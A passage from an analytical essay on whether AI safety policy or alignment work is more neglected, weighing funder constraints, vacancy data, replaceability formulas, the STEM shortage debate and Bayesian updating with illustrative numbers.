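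The evidence from the five groups partly supports each side. According to its founder, METR was short of staff by August, but not of money. MATS, by contrast, had asked readers for donations, and could have made good use of another $10 million if enough of the mentors it turns away were suitable.

### Why policy groups can lack money while donors have plenty

In October 2025, seven months before Muehlhauser's appeal, Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* called efforts to reduce the risks of AI "profoundly underfunded". It claimed that Coefficient Giving could usually offer outside donors opportunities two to five times as cost-effective as the last dollar spent by Good Ventures, the foundation that provides most of Coefficient Giving's money. The article appealed to donors and Muehlhauser appealed to job seekers, so each emphasised what their readers could supply.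 Both claims can still be true, because policy groups in particular can't always use money from the donor who has most of it.

One obstacle is that some projects Coefficient Giving considers outstanding fall outside what Good Ventures will fund. Coefficient Giving gave the example of some conservative groups that might do useful work on AI policy but may not suit Good Ventures. Such a group could have good staff and a good plan and still fail to get money from the largest source, even if Coefficient Giving hired more grantmakers.

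The other obstacle is that a policy group's donors affect how people see it. A right-of-centre group benefits from right-of-centre donors, and a group working on European policy from European ones. Many of Coefficient Giving's main grantees also want any single funder to provide only a minority of their money. If a group will take at most a share s of its budget from one funder, then

largest possible budget = money from everyone else ÷ (1 − s)

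A group that takes at most half of its budget from Coefficient Giving and has raised $600,000 from other donors can spend at most $1.2 million. To spend $2 million, it needs another $400,000 from other donors, which Coefficient Giving can then match. The group is therefore limited by funding, however much money Coefficient Giving has available.

This also helps explain the claim about outside donations. Suppose Good Ventures' last dollar does 1 unit of good and a dollar spent by this group does v units. An outside dollar does v units directly. It also lets Good Ventures move one dollar from a use worth 1 to a use worth v, which adds v − 1. The total is 2v − 1, so an outside dollar does twice as much good as Good Ventures' last dollar if v is 1.5, and five times as much if v is 3. The upper end of the range therefore doesn't require vastly better projects, though Coefficient Giving hasn't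 published the calculation behind the range.

Talos Network is a small example of this. Its 2026 budget was €2.5 million, and it expected previous donors to provide about 80 per cent. It wanted the remaining €500,000 from new donors, starting with the €200,000 for government placements. It listed whether European institutions care who pays as an open question. Its early evidence was that the source of money matters for some placements but isn't decisive for every role.

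Advocacy may face a third obstacle. Coefficient Giving's governance call listed six subjects: technical governance, policy development, company policy, international governance, law and strategic analysis. It didn't list campaigning or lobbying, although the funder said it would consider exceptional proposals on other subjects. One critic, who had run an American advocacy group on AI, estimated that three researchers worked on US AI governance for every advocate. The critic also counted four people with a research outlook for every advocate on grantmaking teams, which might make those teams more comfortable funding research. The critic had classified these people personally and had been disappointed by funders. Funders may also have judged particular advocacy groups to be weak. But if the counts are roughly right, advocacy could lack money without hiring data showing a shortage, because a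 group that can't pay for a post doesn't advertise it.

Money for elections is easier to find. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) describes AI safety political action committees, which raise and spend money on elections, as a major funding force in the American midterms. Leading the Future, a committee that opposes AI regulation and started with more than $100 million, had reported no new donations in the latest quarter. Some donors will clearly fund AI politics on a large scale, but campaign money does little to pay think tank staff and does not fund placements in Brussels.

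Small projects can also have trouble getting funded. The governance call stated a preference for first grants of $200,000 to $2 million a year and directed smaller requests elsewhere. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants of $5,000 to $200,000, was reorganising in 2026, and applicants could expect delays. Manifund and BlueDot also make small grants, but expected to give only about $10 million between them that year. An independent policy researcher who needed $60,000 could therefore struggle to get it, even though large funders couldn't spend their money fast enough that year.

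### How long the money might last

Funders expect much more money from people who own shares in AI companies. TNW's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026) reports that Berger expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. The figure largely repeats an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who put the charitable assets of the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees at about $370 billion and assumed that they would give away 10 per cent a year. Only a fraction would go to AI safety, but 5 per cent would be almost $2 billion a year, more than the seven funders in the August digest expected to give in 2026.

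The projection depended on both companies going public, and Anthropic has since done so. KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that the company has pledged 5 per cent of its shares and that its seven co-founders say they will give away 80 per cent of theirs.

A fall in AI share prices would also reduce the money available. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asked how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80 per cent of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter on the draft quoted an AI estimate of 10 per cent and would have guessed higher, if anything. A fall of that size would cut Ransohoff's $37 billion a year to about $7 billion. Austin Chen suspected that the fortunes of Jaan Tallinn and of Dustin Moskovitz, who funds Good Ventures with Cari Tuna, also depend heavily on AI. If so, the old donors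 would lose money at the same time as the new ones.

Such a fall would affect the two fields unevenly. Alignment researchers at AI companies and at nonprofits would both be at risk, because the same share prices support the companies and the nonprofits' donors. AI policy think tanks and fellowships would also be at risk, but civil servants at the EU AI Office or the UK AI Security Institute would keep their salaries unless governments cut their budgets. Someone who needs five years to become a good supervisor would enter the senior job market in 2031, and funders' statements from 2026 are weak evidence of whether money or people will be scarcer by then.

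## How far a hiring shortage is evidence of neglect

A field can have a hiring shortage without being neglected, because some of its jobs do little good. Neglect also doesn't always show up as a hiring shortage, since there is much useful work that no one is hiring people to do.

### Work that nobody is paid to do

A policy job can be advertised only after someone has thought of it, found or started an organisation to host it, and raised money for the salary. Until then, hiring data can't show whether the work is neglected or just not worth doing.

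Coefficient Giving said in late 2025 that perhaps most of the activities that would improve the outcome of advanced AI had no significant project devoted to them. Its examples included policy work in overlooked countries, technology for checking compliance with AI treaties, better reporting of AI incidents, and software that would make it harder to steal a model from its developer.

Coefficient Giving launched *Project Tailwind* in September 2026 as a public call for founders to fill such gaps. In *About Project Tailwind*, it argues that some basic safety problems in AI have no owner, whereas aviation has incident investigators and finance has independent auditors. The grants range from $200,000 for testing an idea to more than $200 million for an exceptional team.

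The call's list of ideas isn't quite a list of neglected work, though. Coefficient Giving's *Build something important* warns that other people may already be working on a listed idea, and that a listing means only that the funder wants to pay for more work on that idea. Each idea is listed because a grantmaker endorsed it, so the list also reflects what a few grantmakers have had time to think about.

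Policy work in overlooked countries has since begun to attract money. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for proposals that closed in October 2026, offered about $10 million for work on how countries such as Canada, Japan and South Korea could help make AI safer. Julian Hazell, the former Coefficient Giving grantmaker, helped draft it. If one person costs $200,000 a year, $10 million pays for 50 people for a year. Some of those jobs will presumably be advertised, and a few will be hard to fill. The number of vacancies could therefore rise from almost none to dozens just as the work becomes less neglected.

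Vacancy counts also miss the needs of volunteer groups. In *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, Gates (2026) argues that grassroots campaigns have received far less money than other parts of AI safety. Gates founded such a group, and most of the organisations described in the post wrote their own entries, so the claim that their work is valuable needs checking.

A more direct way to look for neglect is to list useful projects and check who is doing them. *AI safety landscape and strategic gaps*, a review for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, does this for a set of project ideas, explaining how each might help and naming any organisations already working on it. This method can find an activity with no employers. But it depends heavily on the reviewer's judgement of what is useful, and a reviewer who splits one broad idea into ten narrow ones will seem to have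 found ten times as much neglect.

### What a vacancy shows about the value of the work

An employer opens a post because it wants the work done and can pay for it, but nonprofits have no customers whose spending would show whether the work is worth the money. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* warns prospective founders that a nonprofit has no rising revenue to show that it's succeeding, that a company's revenue may not track its effect on risk, and that success would mean avoiding a catastrophe, which is nearly impossible to measure. Employers have the same difficulty when deciding which posts to create.

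Suppose an AI company has ten vacancies for researchers who make its models follow instructions more reliably, while a nonprofit has one vacancy for someone to study whether models can evade monitoring. The company's research also improves its product, so it might want those ten people even if nobody feared a catastrophe. If each company post reduces risk by one unit and the nonprofit post reduces it by 20, filling the nonprofit post would reduce risk twice as much as filling all ten company posts. Vacancy counts can mislead in policy too. A new law can create dozens of government posts, as the AI Act did in Brussels, whether or not the work does much to reduce catastrophic risk.

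Employers' statements about how much they value their staff can also be inflated by a surplus of money. *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value on…* points out that an organisation that doesn't know what to do with extra donations will readily say it would give up a lot of them to keep a colleague. If an extra dollar is worth only 20 cents to the organisation, an employee for whom it would forgo $1 million is worth $200,000 in money it could use well. This distortion is likely to be larger in 2026 than when 80,000 Hours ran its surveys in 2017 and 2018, because several large funders now have more money than they can easily spend.

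### How much one more person adds

Even when the work is clearly valuable, the person who gets the job may add little, because someone nearly as good might have done it instead. 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) explains this with a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. If another surgeon would otherwise have taken the post and performed most of them, the first surgeon has saved far fewer than 100 additional lives. As a formula:

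value added = a − q × b

Here a is what the person hired contributes, b is what the next candidate would have contributed, and q is the chance that the employer would otherwise have hired that candidate.

When a fellowship programme admits 40 people, the best applicant it turns away is the forty-first, who is nearly as good as the last person admitted. When an employer fills one job, the best applicant it turns away is the second. 80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?* (2019) simulated applicant pools in which a few people are far better than the rest. Even in those pools, the gap between the tenth and eleventh candidates was only a twentieth of the gap between the first and second.

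A small survey from 2024 gives a rough value for b for senior posts. Leaders of effective altruism organisations estimated how much money would make up for losing their first-choice candidate. They would need an average of about $455,000 if they hired their second choice instead, and $1.45 million if they left the post empty. The runner-up was therefore worth about 69 per cent as much as the first choice. For junior posts, two accounts of the survey give different averages, which put the runner-up at 67 or 81 per cent.

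Those gaps are probably overestimated. The survey had only about seven respondents, and all had an interest in presenting their staff as exceptional. One critic also doubted that hiring processes are reliable enough to pick the same candidate twice. If a second round of tests would have reversed the order of the top two candidates, the difference between them can't be worth much.

The next table takes the 69 per cent for the senior post from the survey, and the other numbers are invented. Each post's full value to its own employer is set at 100, so 100 for the senior post may be worth many times as much as 100 for the junior post.

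| | Crowded fellowship place | Senior post likely to stay empty |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution of the person hired (a) | 100 | 100 |
| Contribution of the next candidate (b) | 98 | 69 |
| Chance of filling the post anyway (q) | 95% | 30% |
| Value added | 7 | 79 |

The chance of filling the post matters even more here than the quality of the runner-up. If the senior employer were as likely to fill its post as the fellowship is, the value added would fall from 79 to 34. Candidates usually have to guess this chance, though 80,000 Hours suggests asking employers what they would do if they couldn't hire the candidate. For grantmakers at Coefficient Giving, lukeprog's account suggests the chance is low.

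Whether a large number of applicants makes a hire more replaceable depends on how ability varies. If ability follows a bell curve, the gap between the best two candidates shrinks as more people apply, and in simulations by 80,000 Hours it levelled off at about 0.3 standard deviations. If a few people are far better than everyone else, the gap can grow with the number of applicants, because a larger pool is more likely to contain one of them. 80,000 Hours also found that mistakes in assessing candidates shrink the gap. It didn't know which distribution of ability fits real jobs.

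### What the runner-up does instead

The simple formula leaves out what happens to the candidate who doesn't get the job. Both 80,000 Hours articles point out that this person is free to do something else useful. A fuller version also counts what the person hired gives up:

value added = a − q × (b − d) − o

where d is the value of the runner-up's alternative work and o is the value of the work that the person hired would otherwise have done.

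If the successful applicant and the displaced candidate both have other work worth 60, taking the fellowship place adds about 4 and taking the senior post adds about 37. The displaced candidate's other work doesn't make taking the crowded fellowship place more valuable, because the successful applicant gives up other work worth just as much. Their other work matters a lot when it differs in value. If the successful fellow's other work is worth only 30, taking the place adds 34.

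Where the senior recruit comes from matters just as much. Someone who leaves a post worth 95 elsewhere in the field for one worth 100 adds only about 2, even though the new employer has filled a post that might have stayed empty for a year.

The runner-up's alternative could also be harmful. *Hiring avoid the candidate bystander effect* describes a runner-up who would otherwise go into AI capabilities research, which makes models more powerful. If that work counts as −20, accepting the fellowship place has a value of −72, and the applicant would do better to decline. Candidates can rarely follow this advice, since they seldom know who the runner-up is or what that person will do next.

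Early on, 80,000 Hours staff sometimes suggested that a worker's direct impact is typically near zero after accounting for replacement. In 2015 they apologised for oversimplifying and for possibly discouraging people from taking good jobs. The formula supports their correction, because the conclusion that a job adds nothing follows from assuming that q is 1 and b equals a, and both assumptions can be badly wrong.

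The fellowship example also shows why a large number of applicants doesn't rule out neglect. One more successful applicant adds about 4, but a donor who pays for one more supervised place lets the next candidate do work worth 98 instead of 60, a gain of 38 before subtracting the cost of the place. The programme can therefore be a good choice for another donor even when it is a poor one for another applicant.

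### Shortage and surplus in American science

Arguments about whether AI alignment or AI policy is short of people resemble a long dispute over whether the United States has too few scientists and engineers. In *STEM crisis or STEM surplus?*, Xue and Larson (2015) reviewed employment data, earlier research and newspaper reports, and interviewed 18 recruiters. They concluded that there were shortages and surpluses at the same time, depending on the occupation, degree, employer and place.

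The labour market has been compared to a set of taxi ranks. Taxis wait for passengers at one rank, as employers wait for workers, while passengers wait for taxis at another. Counting all the taxis and passengers in a city wouldn't show where either queue was, and the queues can reverse by chance from one hour to the next.

Xue and Larson found more than one new PhD for each professorship in every science and engineering field they examined. They estimated that the average engineering professor produces 6.9 new PhDs over a 20-year career. If the number of professorships stays the same, only one of those PhDs can take over the professor's post, so there are posts for about 14 per cent of engineering PhDs. Alignment mentoring can produce a similar surplus. A mentor who takes one fellow a year for 20 years trains 20 possible successors, though a growing field needs more than one of them.

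Government laboratories and their contractors, however, had trouble hiring in a few specialities. One contractor needed only about a dozen PhDs in each of several subjects, including nuclear engineering, but struggled to find that many who were American citizens. A recruiter for government-funded start-ups received dozens of applications from qualified foreign materials scientists but couldn't hire any of them. Recruiters for government work also worried about finding electrical engineers, although private employers didn't mention the problem and unemployment among electrical engineers reached 6.5 per cent in early 2013.

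In AI policy, a think tank fellowship can have many more applicants than places while a government office that hires only its own citizens has empty posts. Averaging the two would misleadingly suggest that policy as a whole is moderately short of people.

Xue and Larson's study has limits that also apply to the newer fields. They found little data on job openings by speciality, and the low unemployment figures did not show how many scientists had moved to other work or taken jobs below their level. They did too few interviews to generalise from. Still, they found a few clear cases of each kind, which is enough to support their main conclusion.

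Their findings also show that a field can have more people than posts while useful work remains undone. Biomedical PhDs far outnumbered academic posts because universities had not created enough posts, even though there were still many diseases to study. A surplus of applicants for alignment or policy fellowships is equally weak evidence that the field has all the effort it needs.

Careless talk of a general shortage has already misled people. According to *The career and the community* (2019), the effective altruism movement's message that it was "talent-constrained" led many talented people, especially recent graduates, to look for jobs they couldn't get, and some became disillusioned with the movement. In a reply to 80,000 Hours' explanation of its surveys, one reader proposed that employers describe exactly the kind of person they would hire in any number, and publish the number of applicants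 per place for everyone else. Candidates could then tell whether employers were short of people like them.

### What hiring data add to spending totals

The main alternative to hiring data is to add up what each field spends, but those totals also have serious faults. They can make a field look much less neglected before the work itself has grown. Coefficient Giving's commitments to AI safety grew about sixfold between 2024 and 2026, but it says that organisations need time to plan, hire and expand, so much of the money will not become research for a year or more. Hiring data give an early sign of whether it will.

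For example, suppose donors raise a field's annual budget from $100 million to $300 million, but the field has only enough supervisors to spend $150 million well. Useful effort has then grown by half, although the budget has tripled. Senior posts that stay empty despite good pay would reveal the problem long before anyone could judge the research.

Hiring data are also current, and they record choices by people who lose something if they choose badly. An employer who leaves a post empty goes without the work, and an experienced professional who turns down an offer gives up a job. These choices are better evidence than an employer's general statement that talent is scarce, which the employer can make without giving anything up. They also concern the next person to join, whereas a spending total describes everyone already there.

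Project Tailwind could provide unusually good evidence of this kind. Coefficient Giving says founders can budget for salaries that compete for top people, and it invites anyone held back mainly by pay to get in touch because the problem is usually solvable. This removes low pay as an explanation for a shortage. If the call still attracts few credible founders, founders are probably scarce. If it attracts many whom Coefficient Giving has no time to assess, grantmakers are the scarcer group. Coefficient Giving doesn't expect to answer every submission, so it would need to count the proposals it judged weak separately from those it never properly considered to distinguish these cases.

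### How far each signal should move a reader

Someone who is unsure which field is more neglected can use Bayes' rule to decide how much a piece of evidence should matter. What counts is how much likelier the evidence would be if policy were more neglected than if alignment were:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the signal if policy is more neglected ÷ chance of the signal if alignment is more neglected)

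The probabilities below are invented for illustration. The reader starts out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that policy is the more neglected field, and the last column gives the reader's estimate after seeing that signal alone. The last two signals are hypothetical because nobody has collected the data.

| Signal | Chance if policy is more neglected | Chance if alignment is more neglected | New chance that policy is more neglected |
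|---|---|---|---|
| Policy fellowships have more applicants per place | 75% | 80% | 48% |
| Experienced alignment researchers earn more | 90% | 95% | 49% |
| Alignment employers say they lack supervisors | 60% | 75% | 44% |
| Policy employers say they lack people with government experience | 75% | 60% | 56% |
| Senior policy posts stay empty twice as long as alignment posts with equally competitive pay | 50% | 25% | 67% |
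| A careful list of useful projects finds many more with nobody working on them in policy | 60% | 20% | 75% |

In the first row, the odds go from 1 to 75 ÷ 80, or 0.94, which is a probability of 48 per cent. The applicant ratio barely changes the reader's estimate because short application forms, wide eligibility and good publicity would attract many applicants to policy fellowships whichever field was more neglected. The salary gap changes it even less, since AI companies would bid up technical pay in either case.

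A reader who thinks queues mostly reflect how crowded a field is could reasonably put the chances in the first row at 40 and 80 per cent, which would lower the result to 33 per cent. They would then have to explain why two policy programmes in the same field can differ sevenfold in applicants per place.

With these numbers, the two statements from employers cancel out exactly, because one multiplies the odds by 0.8 and the other by 1.25. A reader who heard from employers in only one field would lean towards that field. Far more of the published interviews are with alignment employers, so counting complaints would give the wrong answer.

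Several signals can also come from the same source. Three independent surveys that each multiplied the odds by 1.25 would together raise the probability that policy is more neglected from 50 to 66 per cent. If the same few policy directors had answered all three, the second and third surveys would add almost nothing, and the probability would stay near 56 per cent.
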